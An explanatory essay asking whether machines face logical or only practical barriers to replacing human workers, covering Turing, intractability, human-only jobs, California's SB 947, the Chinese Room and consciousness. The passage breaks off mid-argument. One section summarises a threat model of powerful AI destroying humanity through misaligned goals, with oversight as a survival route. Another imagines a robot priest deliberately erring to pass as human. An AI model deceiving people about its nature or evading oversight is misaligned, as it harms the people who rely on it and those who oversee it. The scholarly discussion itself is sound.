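# Is There a Logical Barrier to Machines Replacing Humans, or Only a Practical One?

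## What "impossible in principle" means, and what would count as replacement

People have asked whether machines could one day do everything that humans do for about as long as there have been electronic computers. Alan Turing gave the question its modern form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he asked whether machines can think and answered nine objections to the idea. The question is easier to handle if we ask it about a single job, such as whether a machine could do everything an accountant does. An accountant records payments, reconciles the books with the bank, prepares tax returns, advises clients and signs accounts that other people rely on.

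Someone who answers "no" may mean that the idea contradicts itself or that the laws of physics forbid such a machine. Or they may mean only that nobody knows how to build one, that it would cost more than the accountant's salary, or that the law requires a human signature. Parliament could remove that legal requirement with one vote, unlike a contradiction, which is permanent. "Impossible in principle" usually refers to a contradiction or a physical limit, but people who use the phrase do not always make clear which.

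### Seven kinds of "could not"

One question separates the kinds: what would have to change for the obstacle to vanish?

| Kind of obstacle | Example | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Logical impossibility: the description contradicts itself or a theorem | A fraction of whole numbers whose square is exactly 2 | Nothing could |
| Conceptual impossibility: the meanings of the words conflict | A firm's independent audit of itself | The meaning of a word |
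| Physical impossibility: the description is consistent but breaks a law of nature | A tax return that travels to Mars faster than light | The laws of nature |
| Intractability: an answer is computable, but the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the problem | Perfect chess | The demand for a perfect answer |
| Missing knowledge | A computer that holds a conversation, in 1950 | A discovery |
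| High cost | A bookkeeping robot at ten times a bookkeeper's wage | A price |
| Legal or social refusal | Accounts that are valid only with a human signature | A law, or people's preferences |

The first two kinds are closely related. A conceptual impossibility is also a contradiction, but one that appears only when you spell out what the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* calls a statement logically possible in a system of logic if it is consistent with the system's axioms. "Italy will win the 2008 world cup" is logically possible in propositional logic, which has no rules about football. The entry also counts it as conceptually possible that the earth is flat. Both standards are easy to meet, so showing that a machine accountant involves no contradiction doesn't establish whether one will ever exist.

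Philosophers still dispute whether the laws of nature have their own kind of necessity (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Varieties of Modality*). For the accountant, it is enough that no amount of money or skill can overcome these laws.

Intractability is hard to classify because it is partly a matter of mathematics and partly a shortage of resources. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, explains it with chess. A perfect way to play exists, as it does for noughts and crosses, and a program could find it by working through every move and every reply. The complete tree of moves for noughts and crosses fits on a sheet of paper, but the one for chess would need more space and time than the universe contains. Computers still play superb chess because they solve an easier problem whose answer is good enough.

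Similar cases arise in office work. Suppose a payment of £50,000 arrives without a reference, and a clerk wants to know which of 300 unpaid invoices it covers. Trying every combination would mean checking 2<sup>300</sup> of them, around 10<sup>90</sup>. A program can instead build up a list of the totals the invoices can reach, to the penny, in about 1.5 billion small steps, which takes a laptop seconds. So proving that one method is impractical doesn't prove that the problem can't be solved. Proving that perfection is out of reach also doesn't show that a machine would do worse than a person.

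Showing that no program can do something requires a mathematical argument, however many programs have failed. Because no such argument against machine cognition has been generally accepted, as other proofs of uncomputability have, Rapaport concludes that there is "currently no known logical or mathematical reason" to expect AI to fail. His conclusion does not cover physical limits, and he allows that people might find a complete computational theory of cognition and still never build a machine that runs it.

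### Algorithms, Turing machines and formal systems

Some of the best-known arguments for a barrier rest on theorems about computation, and a few technical terms come with them.

An algorithm is a list of instructions that completes a task when a machine or a person carries it out step by step. For example, a person can find the largest number in a column by remembering the first entry, going down the column, replacing the remembered entry with any larger one, and reporting the remembered entry at the bottom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a gap in this definition, which is that what counts as an instruction may depend on what the machine can do.

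Turing closed the gap in 1936 with a simple imaginary machine. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Harvey Mudd College's course page *Turing Machines* explains that these features come from assumptions about a human calculating on paper. Two rules are enough to add one to a number written in tally strokes: on a stroke, move one square to the right; on a blank, write a stroke and stop. If the head starts on the leftmost of three strokes, the machine leaves four.

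A universal machine takes the table of another machine as data and does what that machine would do. Turing's example is a wheel that moves through three positions, one each second, unless someone holds it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the positions. A computer that stores the wheel's table can imitate it by looking up the next position from the current one and the state of the lever, then reporting whether the lamp is lit. With a different table, it imitates a different machine. Turing concluded that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, apart from speed and storage. A newer chip is faster, but it cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.

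A formal system consists of axioms, which are starting formulas, and rules for deriving further formulas from them. For example, a system whose only axiom is a single stroke and whose only rule is to add two strokes yields one stroke, three, five and so on. Nobody can ever derive four strokes, because adding two to an odd number always gives an odd number. A proof of logical impossibility similarly rules out every possible attempt, including those nobody has made.

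Tamburrini (1998) points out in *Turing machines* that theorems about what Turing machines cannot do become absolute limits on computing agents only when combined with the Church-Turing thesis. According to this thesis, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by following rules mechanically.

Even then, "no digital computer can" is a weaker claim than "no machine can". A machine is any artefact, and engineers might build one from analogue circuits or living tissue. Turing met this difficulty when he was deciding which machines could enter his test. He wanted to allow every engineering technique but exclude "men born in the usual manner". Then he noticed that biologists might some day rear a complete person from a single skin cell, which he did not want to count as constructing a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers. A theorem showing that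 no digital computer could do the accountant's job would apply to another kind of machine only if a Turing machine could compute what that machine does.

### Four levels of replacement

A machine replaces a human when it produces the results people needed the human for, so that they no longer need the human. How much this requires depends on the scale of the replacement.

Replacement could refer to a single task, a job, all paid work or control of affairs. Matching invoices to payments is a task. An accountant's job combines many tasks with things that hardly look like tasks, such as sensing that a set of figures is odd, calming a client or answering for a mistake. All paid work means everything people pay humans to do, including work that buyers want only from a human. Control of affairs is the power to decide what happens in some domain, such as a firm's spending or a country's defence.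 A person can keep the recognised right to control but lose control in practice. For example, a finance director has lost most of her control over the budget if she signs every one a program proposes and could no longer draw one up herself.

A barrier at one level does not by itself establish a barrier at another. A law that requires a human signature prevents a machine from taking over an accountant's whole job, but the machine may still do all the work leading up to the signature, and a practice that employed ten accountants may then need only one. A barrier to a single task matters to a job only if the job includes that task and humans can do it. A machine's inability to play perfect chess, for example, would not keep it from replacing accountants, who cannot play perfect chess either and do not need to for their work.

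"All paid work" is the easiest of the four claims to refute, because one exception is enough. If parishioners never accept a machine as their pastor, machines will never do all paid work, but they might still do the rest, run the treasury and command the army. Conversely, machines could do every paid job while humans owned them, voted and gave the orders.

### Turing's nine objections

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether any imaginable digital computer would do well at this game, rather than whether the computers of 1950 would, which makes it a question of principle. He also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage would play so well that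 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He thought the remaining problem was mainly that no one yet knew how to write the program. The game tests only conversation, and the interrogator cannot ask for a practical demonstration, so a machine's success would not show whether it could mend a pipe.

Of the nine objections, only the mathematical one would, if it were sound, establish a logical impossibility. It starts from results by Kurt Gödel, Turing and others, which imply that any given machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits.

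The argument from continuity applies only to digital computers. The nervous system does not move in discrete steps, so a machine that does cannot reproduce its behaviour exactly. Turing granted this but denied that it mattered in the imitation game. A digital computer cannot predict the exact figure that an analogue calculating machine will print for π, but it can pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator will find it hard to tell the difference.

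A third argument, from the informality of behaviour, holds that people are not machines because no rulebook covers everything a person might have to do, such as how to respond when the red and green traffic lights come on together. Turing replied that this confuses rules that a person consciously follows with laws of nature that govern a person's body. The lack of a complete set of rules does not show that there is no complete set of laws.

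Other objections concern what counts as thinking. In a 1949 lecture, Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that, if this view is taken to its extreme, nobody can know that anybody else thinks, and that in practice examiners find out by asking questions. According to the theological objection, thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given only to humans. The test question has a peculiar result here, because the obstacle would vanish if God decided otherwise. Turing made roughly this point when he replied that an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant.

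People had also mistaken some practical obstacles for necessary ones. They said machines would never be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing suspected they were generalising from the small, single-purpose machines they had seen. Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing similarly thought she had fairly described the evidence available to her, but that it did not settle what later machines could do.

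The oddest of the nine objections is the argument from extra-sensory perception, which says that a telepathic human could beat a computer at guessing cards. This would be a physical barrier if telepathy existed. Turing thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, a view few scientists would share today, and he proposed a telepathy-proof room for his test. The remaining objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they cannot exist. Turing offered consolation instead of a refutation, and connected the objection with the wish that humans should not lose their "commanding position".

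Refuting nine objections does not prove that a thinking machine can exist, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. His friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, said that Turing meant the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as propaganda. People were still looking for positive arguments decades later. *Rigorous academic arguments on whether AIs can replace all human workers?*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, is a request for such arguments and cites only a mathematical one on the opposing side.

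### A barrier as a way to survive

The hope that Turing met with consolation has a more careful version in the study of catastrophic risk. *AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 article by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails. People might ban the research (a cultural plateau), the systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems (oversight). The remaining possibility is a technical plateau: "Scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful."

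A technical plateau need not be a logical impossibility. In the plateau story, researchers fail because the science is too difficult. If they kept failing for the few thousand years that the article considers, this would protect humanity as well as a logical impossibility would. Cappelen and colleagues also mention the stronger idea that superintelligence is "impossible, or even incoherent". Intelligence may be a bundle of abilities with no common scale. The barrier would then be conceptual, in the terms above, because "more intelligent than humans overall" would have no clear meaning.

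Cappelen and colleagues take one reply to this objection from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a mind with ordinary human thoughts that ran a trillion times faster would be superior in a clear sense. A second reply is stronger because it works even if the objection is entirely correct. Millions of systems at roughly human level, in charge of much of the economy and of weapons, could threaten humanity without being superintelligent in any sense. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI systems may come to improve AI systems, and that performance has so far risen predictably with computing power. Critics answer that planning will not emerge from larger language models, or that human-written training data will run out. These difficulties seem to Cappelen and colleagues to matter more for the coming decades than for the coming millennia.

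Cappelen and colleagues don't give their own estimate of how likely a technical plateau is. They work through sample profiles in which its probability ranges from 5 to 90 per cent. A plateau is the first of four survival stories, and they calculate the risk of destruction by multiplying together the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every story has a 50 per cent chance, the risk is 6.25 per cent. If every story has a 90 per cent chance, the risk is one in ten thousand, but they call that level of optimism inappropriate. The result depends heavily on the plateau. With the other three stories at 50 per cent, the risk is 12.5 per cent if a plateau has no chance of happening and zero if it is certain. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the inputs. In their December 2025 replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues also accept that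 the method gives an upper bound on the risk, since humanity may have ways to survive that are not among the four.

If the plateau is real, it "requires very little of us" to avoid doom, so mistakenly believing in one would be dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues count a plateau only if it excludes systems powerful enough to destroy humanity, whether through misuse by terrorists or through the systems' own misaligned goals. In their replies, they add that even fairly weak systems would count as powerful enough if they caused extinction over hundreds of years. A proof that no machine can be a pastor or play perfect chess would not rule out such systems. Even a technical plateau in their sense might not protect human control, because they do not count a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives as an existential risk.

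## Work that only a human can do by definition

No machine can win a race that is open only to humans, however fast it runs, because the winner must be human and a machine is not. Almost everyone accepts that such a win is conceptually impossible. Turing imagined biologists rearing a person from a single skin cell. That person might count as both an artefact and a human, but an employer who hired them would still be hiring a human.

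A barrier that rests on a definition lasts only as long as the words keep their meanings. In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and observatories and armies employed many of them. By that definition no machine could be a computer, but arguing this would not have protected anyone's job.

### Definition, rule and preference

A job might need a human for three reasons, which people often confuse. Being human may be part of the job's description, a rule may reserve the job for humans, or buyers may prefer a human. To tell these reasons apart, suppose a machine did everything else as well as a human. A machine that ran the fastest marathon still would not have won a race for humans. A machine on a jury would have no legal standing, but lawmakers could give it some. A machine that served drinks would be doing the bartender's job, even if customers preferred a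 human.

Like the marathon, a survivor's testimony about an earthquake is human by definition. A machine might describe the earthquake more accurately, but it cannot testify as the person who lived through it. This definition is so narrow that it excludes other humans too. A painting by Picasso is similarly defined by who made it. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, the economist Adam Ozimek describes a supposed Picasso that had sold for $2 million and was found in 2008 to be a forgery. The owner was unhappy even though it was a perfect visual copy. Still, the forgery had sold as a Picasso, although by definition it was not one.

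Jurors, voters and heads of state have to be human because of rules, not by definition. In 1918, the British Parliament first let some women vote in general elections, which changed who could vote but left the meaning of "voter" the same. A parliament could give a machine a vote in the same way, though that might be unwise.

Lawmakers can also require a human for work that did not legally need one before. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) describes its rules, which apply from 1 July 2027. If an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system's output to fire or discipline someone, a human must corroborate the decision from the underlying information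 or from other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate or misleading. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system and that a human checked the result.

A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a wider bill of the same name that also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). Whether a firing in California needs a human has therefore depended on the governor's opinion of each bill.

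The act also leaves more to machines than its name suggests. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, but an employer may still let software pick the names if a person then backs up each choice. One manager in four reportedly uses AI often or always to help decide whom to cut, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. Workers' protection will depend on how carefully the reviewers check. The same package of laws bars lawyers from handing core legal work over entirely to AI, and bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Lawmakers passed these rules because they thought software could do the work, or that employers would try to make it, whereas work that is human by definition, such as winning a human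 marathon, needs no such law.

Ozimek's main example is the player piano, which Edwin Votey invented in 1895 and which needed a human only to pump the pedals. The player piano has almost disappeared, but hotels and restaurants still hire pianists because guests prefer a human performer. Cardiff Garcia, who hosts the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), a podcast about Ozimek's essay, introduced the subject as what AI "cannot do, by definition". A machine cannot, by definition, give a human performance, but the definition does not guarantee that hotel guests will want one.

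All three reasons can apply to the same event, such as a chess tournament. No program can be the best human chess player, tournament rules forbid players to consult one, and the public prefers to watch people. The economist Daniel Susskind points out in *What will remain for people to do* that the public kept this preference even after programs had thoroughly beaten human players. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero played a hundred games against the best existing chess program without losing one, yet by the end of 2022 chess was more popular than it had been for decades.

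Susskind does not expect every such preference to last, because a large enough improvement in the result could usually change people's minds. He doubts, for example, that patients will always insist on a human doctor's diagnosis, however good the alternative becomes. Listeners might even come to value a piece of music because a machine made it, out of awe at a system that draws on more human experience than any one composer could have.

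### Judge, therapist, friend and scapegoat

For some roles, it is hard to say whether the concept itself requires a human or only present practice does. Susskind reports several arguments that a human ought to sentence a defendant. On a Kantian view, humans, as rational creatures, have a capacity for moral judgement that a machine could only copy. The philosopher John Tasioulas finds solidarity in human judgement because judge and defendant share a rational nature. But *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) suggests that well-calibrated artificial judges might be more accurate and more humane than human judges, whose decisions are noisy and biased.

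Most arguments for human judges are about who should do the job, and they would have little point if a machine could not do it. The Kantian argument goes further, since it implies that a machine's verdict would not be a real moral judgement. Even if that is right, the machine could still issue a verdict, and bailiffs could still enforce it. Defendants would lose a human judgement, which may matter a great deal to them, but the court would still decide cases.

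Whether a machine could replace a therapist depends largely on what the patient wants. If she wants her panic attacks to stop, she can judge the machine by whether they stop. She may also want somebody to feel her distress with her. Susskind thinks that machines are often already better than people at understanding another person's emotions, but have made no progress in feeling them. On his account, no present machine can share her distress. This objection would not apply to a machine that could feel, even though it would not be human.

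Friendship may also require someone who cares, but that need not be a human, since people already call dogs their friends. You could argue that present chatbots don't qualify, because a friend cares about you and chose you, whereas a company tuned the chatbot to please whoever pays. Even so, the definition of friendship may not exclude a machine that did care. Whether a machine could care belongs with the questions about consciousness.

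Taking the blame looks like the job most secure from machines, since some philosophers hold that only a human can be morally responsible. But companies already do part of this job when courts make them pay damages, and lawmakers could require a machine to carry insurance or hold money for the same purpose. It is harder to see how anyone could punish a machine. Prison is a punishment because the prisoner minds being there, and when a court fines a company, its owners lose money. So blame seems to need someone with something to lose, which at present means a human, though the concept of blame doesn't obviously limit it to humans.

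Even if taking the blame remains a human job, it may not be a job worth having. For example, a finance director who signs whatever budget a program proposes would still take the blame for it.

### Filling a role and removing a need

Defining a job as one that only a human can hold protects less work than it seems to, mainly because a machine can replace the human without holding the job.

Cinemas used to employ musicians to accompany silent films. After *The Jazz Singer* appeared with recorded sound in 1927, musicians set up the Music Defense League, which spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music". They lost. Films now came with music, so cinemas stopped needing live accompaniment, and the job disappeared without a machine taking it over. Cameras similarly replaced much portrait painting, because many sitters had only wanted a likeness, and a photograph gave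 them one even though it isn't a painting.

Susskind gives the everyday examples of self-checkouts, which don't smile at customers, and tax software, which doesn't reassure them. He argues that professionals who said their work required empathy were often describing how they did it, while their customers only wanted to pay for their shopping or file a tax return. An accountant could define her job as giving human advice about tax, and she would be right that no machine can do that, but her clients could still switch to tax software.

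Roles that the law reserves for humans can lose their purpose too. If two companies agree in advance to accept a program's ruling on any dispute between them, they may never need a judge, even though all judges are still human. A country could keep a human head of state for centuries while programs made all the decisions, so people could lose control of the country without anyone breaking a rule.

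The barrier holds fully only when people want the work to come from a human. Someone who wants to hear from the survivor of an earthquake will not accept a better description from a machine. Economists would have to work out how many jobs are like this.

### How much work could rest on a demand for humans

Korinek and Juelfs call a job "nostalgic" if people want a human to do it just because that worker is human, although a machine could do it better and more cheaply. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They set three conditions for such jobs to last. First, people must be able to tell humans from machines, which might be hard if a robot priest understood the human psyche better than any human priest and made small deliberate mistakes to pass as human. Second, people must still prefer humans when machines have an equal or better record. Third, they must have enough income, from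 wages or capital, to pay for human workers.

If enough of these jobs met all three conditions, wages could stay above the cost of living. If too few did, everyone else would compete for the same jobs, and wages could fall below it. Korinek and Juelfs make the related point that human labour can be essential even when almost nobody can earn a living from it. Their example is an economy that needs one worker to press the machines' on-switch each morning.

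Ozimek cites American employment figures as evidence that the demand is large. More than 200,000 people work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850. Another 1.9 million work as waiters, although restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, and official forecasters expect that number to fall by only 1 per cent over a decade. Self-checkouts have not replaced the country's 3.2 million cashiers either.

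These figures are weaker evidence than they look. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so musicians are roughly one worker in 800. A reader replied to Ozimek that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 but the number of musicians only two and a half times, which would mean about half as many musicians per person. Ozimek also goes too far in calling the waiter's job fully automated "on paper", because a tablet cannot carry plates. The totals don't show how many waiters and cashiers keep their jobs because customers like them and how many because the machines do only part of the work.

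Ozimek accepts that lower prices can outweigh the human touch, as they did with most furniture. He is optimistic because he thinks people buy more of the human touch as they get richer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a camp in the debate over AI and jobs that similarly hopes an economic surplus from AI will create many jobs in human-centred work.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, gives the most detailed version of this argument. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Machinery made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. Imas expects AI to make most goods cheap in the same way, and spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what the customer buys. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and clergy as well as artists.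 In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, but the gap was much larger for categories such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education. That fits his argument, although much of what people pay for in a restaurant or a college is not human company.

Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. When there was only one copy instead of many, the value of a human-made print rose by 44 per cent and the value of an AI-made print by 21 per cent. These percentages measure what people pay for exclusivity, so they don't show how much more people will pay for a human artist. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that bidders also valued a single human-made print much more highly than a single AI-made one, but he gave no figure. Preferences about art prints may also be weak evidence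 of whether people prefer human workers in other jobs, such as nursing.

In the same interview, the economist Phil Trammell argued that demand for humans will probably stay a tiny share of spending. He imagined a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict what people would buy once machines made everything cheap. The Mongolian might expect everyone to have enough yurts, yogurt and horses, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Trammell expects automated industries to keep producing new things, though he added that it could go either way.

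Imas accepts that the share of income going to workers may fall, and claims only that it won't fall to zero. He told Patel that nobody has the data to say which jobs are relational. To get that data, researchers would have to ask people what they would pay for a service done entirely by machines, and what they would pay if a human did one part of it, such as a doctor delivering a diagnosis. Until somebody does this on a large scale, the argument is mostly about which historical analogy to trust. A relational job might also contain little work for a human. If patients want a human only for the conversation, a hospital could automate everything else and employ far fewer doctors.

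### Nilsson's employment test

Jobs that are human by definition also complicate attempts to measure machine intelligence by the jobs machines can do. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing Turing's test with an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. Progress towards human-level AI would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do. In his lecture slides, Nilsson listed receptionists, financial examiners, computer programmers, housekeeping cleaners and convention planners, among others.

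Unlike Turing's game, Nilsson's test includes physical work such as cleaning hotel rooms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) compares it with other definitions of artificial general intelligence, including the researcher Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot has to enrol at a university and earn a degree in the same way as human students. The institute describes Nilsson's test as even more demanding.

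If a test of machine intelligence counts every job people do, no machine could ever score 100 per cent, because some people earn a living by winning human races. It would be odd to conclude from this that no machine can have human-level intelligence. Being barred from voting doesn't make a foreigner less intelligent, and being barred from a jury shouldn't count against a machine's intelligence either. The obvious fix is to exclude jobs that require a human by definition or by law, and to judge the rest by the quality of the work, even if customers would prefer a person.

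Susskind's definition of AGI needs the same correction. He defines it as machines that can do all economically useful tasks more productively than humans, but argues that some tasks would still be left for people, partly because customers want a human to do them. If being human is part of such a task, no machine can do it, and AGI in his sense is impossible however capable machines become. His definition makes sense only if "tasks" means the parts of the work that do not include being human.

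With that correction, the employment test measures only performance. A program that books the rooms, calms the angry guests and gets the bills right has done the receptionist's job, whether or not it understands anything the guests say.

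## Whether replacement requires understanding, consciousness or a will

Some people would say that a program that handles every hotel guest's complaint but understands nothing has not really done the receptionist's job. Others say a machine could never rule anyone, whatever it did with our money or our armies, because ruling involves wanting something. Both groups assume that a machine can replace a human only if it has something inside it, such as understanding, consciousness or a will.

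### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that programs do not understand. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it specifies, and passes them back. He doesn't know that the slips are questions, but the rulebook is so good that his answers read like a native speaker's.

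He was attacking the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His argument has three premises:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who runs that program understands Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program, because he follows the same rules as a computer would.
3. The man understands no Chinese.

If all three are true, running the right program is not enough for understanding. Searle later argued more generally that a program handles symbols by their shape, while a thought is about something, and a symbol's shape never determines what the symbol is about.

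Critics who give the "systems reply" reject the first premise. They compare the man to a computer's processor, and say that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. His critics can reply that his head would then hold two minds, one that says in English that it knows no Chinese and another that says in fluent Chinese that it does. Searle thought this absurd. Testing the man's answers couldn't settle the dispute, because both sides expect the same answers.

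The "robot reply" is that the man fails to understand because his symbols have no connection with the world. If the computer were inside a robot with cameras and arms, the character for "rice" would be connected to actual rice. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. He would receive the cameras' signals as more meaningless symbols, and some of the symbols he passed out would move the arms, but he would not know where the signals came from or what his symbols did.

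If a customer wrote to a company in Chinese to ask for a refund, Searle's room could handle the request. Searle stipulates that the room's replies are as good as a native speaker's, so the company would no longer need a Chinese-speaking clerk. In the robot version of his thought experiment, he still understands nothing, but the robot's arms pick up real objects. If his argument is sound, a program cannot produce understanding just by running, but machines could still replace every clerk. Searle also did not rule out machines that think, since he regarded the brain as a machine.

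Many programs doing a clerk's job may eventually mishandle an unusual complaint because they understand nothing. The Chinese Room can't be evidence for this, because the room makes no more mistakes than a native speaker. If good work did require understanding, Searle's room could not exist, and a machine that worked well would have shown that it understood. So an employer can judge the machine by its work whether or not good work requires understanding.

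### Real proofs and simulated rain

Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. In 1981 the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that if a program simulated a good mathematician and printed out proofs, nobody would complain that the proofs were only simulated. A list of steps that each follow from earlier ones is a proof, whatever produced it. The steps do have to be correct, because a mathematics department would have no use for a program that printed convincing but meaningless formulas.

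A simulation of rain produces no water, but a copy of a proof is as good as the original because a proof is a pattern of symbols. Dennett's contrast was between milk and songs. Much office work resembles the song. If a simulated accountant prepares a tax return, the result is a tax return, and the tax office can check it and send a bill. The same is true of translations, contracts and computer code.

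Plumbing looks more like producing milk, since a simulated plumber can't mend real pipes. But a plumber's brain contributes control of the hands, and Dennett argued that control of a body is an abstract product. If engineers connect the program to a robot, its output can turn a real wrench. The robot also needs good arms, but building them is an engineering problem.

A simulation seems to fall short when the customer wants somebody to be in a certain state of mind. For example, a patient may want her therapist to feel her distress. If Searle is right that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, simulated sympathy is not real sympathy.

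In 1997 Searle criticised Roger Penrose, who argues from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Searle held that a simulated mathematician "would be able to do in practice what mathematicians do", for example by printing out proofs, though he still denied that it would understand them. Penrose would say that nobody could build such a simulation. That is a claim about what computers can produce, and Searle's argument about understanding does not support it.

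### Which objections to machine consciousness concern work

Arguments about consciousness need the same sorting. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, classify fourteen objections to the idea that a digital computer could be conscious. By "conscious" they mean that there is something it is like to be the computer, as there is something it is like for a person to taste chocolate. They place each objection at one of three levels, and their scheme is easy to extend to work:

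| Level | What a conscious system needs, on this kind of objection | Would a machine that lacked it do worse work? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | An ability that no computer has, or that takes too much computation | Yes, if the work calls for that ability |
| Algorithm | A particular way of reaching its answers, such as analogue processing | Not if another way gives the same answers in time |
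| Physical make-up | A particular material or causal structure, such as living tissue | Not if another material gives the same answers in time |

Only three of the fourteen objections are at the level of inputs and outputs: Penrose's argument from Gödel, an argument that consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and surroundings, and an argument that consciousness would take too much computation. If one of them is sound, there may be work that computers cannot do. An objector would still have to show that the missing ability matters to the job. Preparing a tax return, for example, does not seem to require an uncomputable function.

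Campero and colleagues also grade the objections by strength. The weakest challenge only the theory that computation is what makes a system conscious, stronger ones imply that digital consciousness is improbable, and the strongest imply that it is impossible. Even a very strong objection to machine consciousness can be irrelevant to whether machines can do human work. Integrated information theory, for instance, measures consciousness by how the parts of a system affect one another, and some of its supporters conclude that no ordinary digital computer can be conscious. According to the theory, a network in which signals travel only forwards has no consciousness. But engineers can build such a network for any pattern of inputs and outputs, so Campero and colleagues conclude that an unconscious system could perform any behaviour that a conscious one can. They reproduce an example in which three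 small networks each send a signal after counting eight inputs, but receive quite different consciousness scores under the theory.

Another objection to the view that computation is enough for consciousness concerns time. If someone paused a computer halfway through an experience and restarted it 1,000 years later, it is unclear whether the experience would last 1,000 years. Timing also matters for a hotel receptionist, who must answer promptly, but for reasons unrelated to experience.

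The objection from analogue processing is harder to classify. Brains rely on continuous quantities, such as the exact timing of nerve signals. Turing's reply to the argument from continuity applies here too. If a digital approximation is good enough for the work, the difference between analogue and digital affects at most what the machine feels. But if brains use analogue processes to compute something that no digital computer can, the difference also affects what the machine can do. Campero and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether brains do this.

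They leave the Chinese Room unclassified because it could be aimed at old-fashioned programs with explicit rules or at every kind of computation. The choice makes little difference for questions about work, since Searle's room gives perfect answers on both readings.

Some researchers, including Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, argue that current algorithms lack something that general intelligence needs. If they are right, the machines will get things wrong, which gives an employer more reason to worry about this argument than about integrated information theory. But Campero and colleagues note that such arguments can point towards a different computational approach that would succeed. In that case the obstacle is missing knowledge, which a discovery could supply.

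Even if only living tissue can be conscious, some machines could still replace human workers. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes a conference contributor named Watanabe, who allowed in 1960 that a machine made of protein might be conscious but said it would then be "no longer a machine, it is a man-made animal". Whatever we call it, a man-made animal that kept the books would still be an artefact, so a machine would still have replaced a bookkeeper.

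In *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), the historian Sungook Hong argues that thinking machines led people in that decade to look for the essence of humanity in feelings instead of intelligence. They may have been right, but a company that pays for bookkeeping is not usually paying for the bookkeeper's feelings.

### Whether a machine can originate anything

The case against machines in control usually begins with Ada Lovelace's remark in 1843 that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything, but could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Readers have turned this into a general objection that whatever a machine does is really done by the people who programmed it. If so, a machine could never take control from people, because its decisions would always be those of its programmers.

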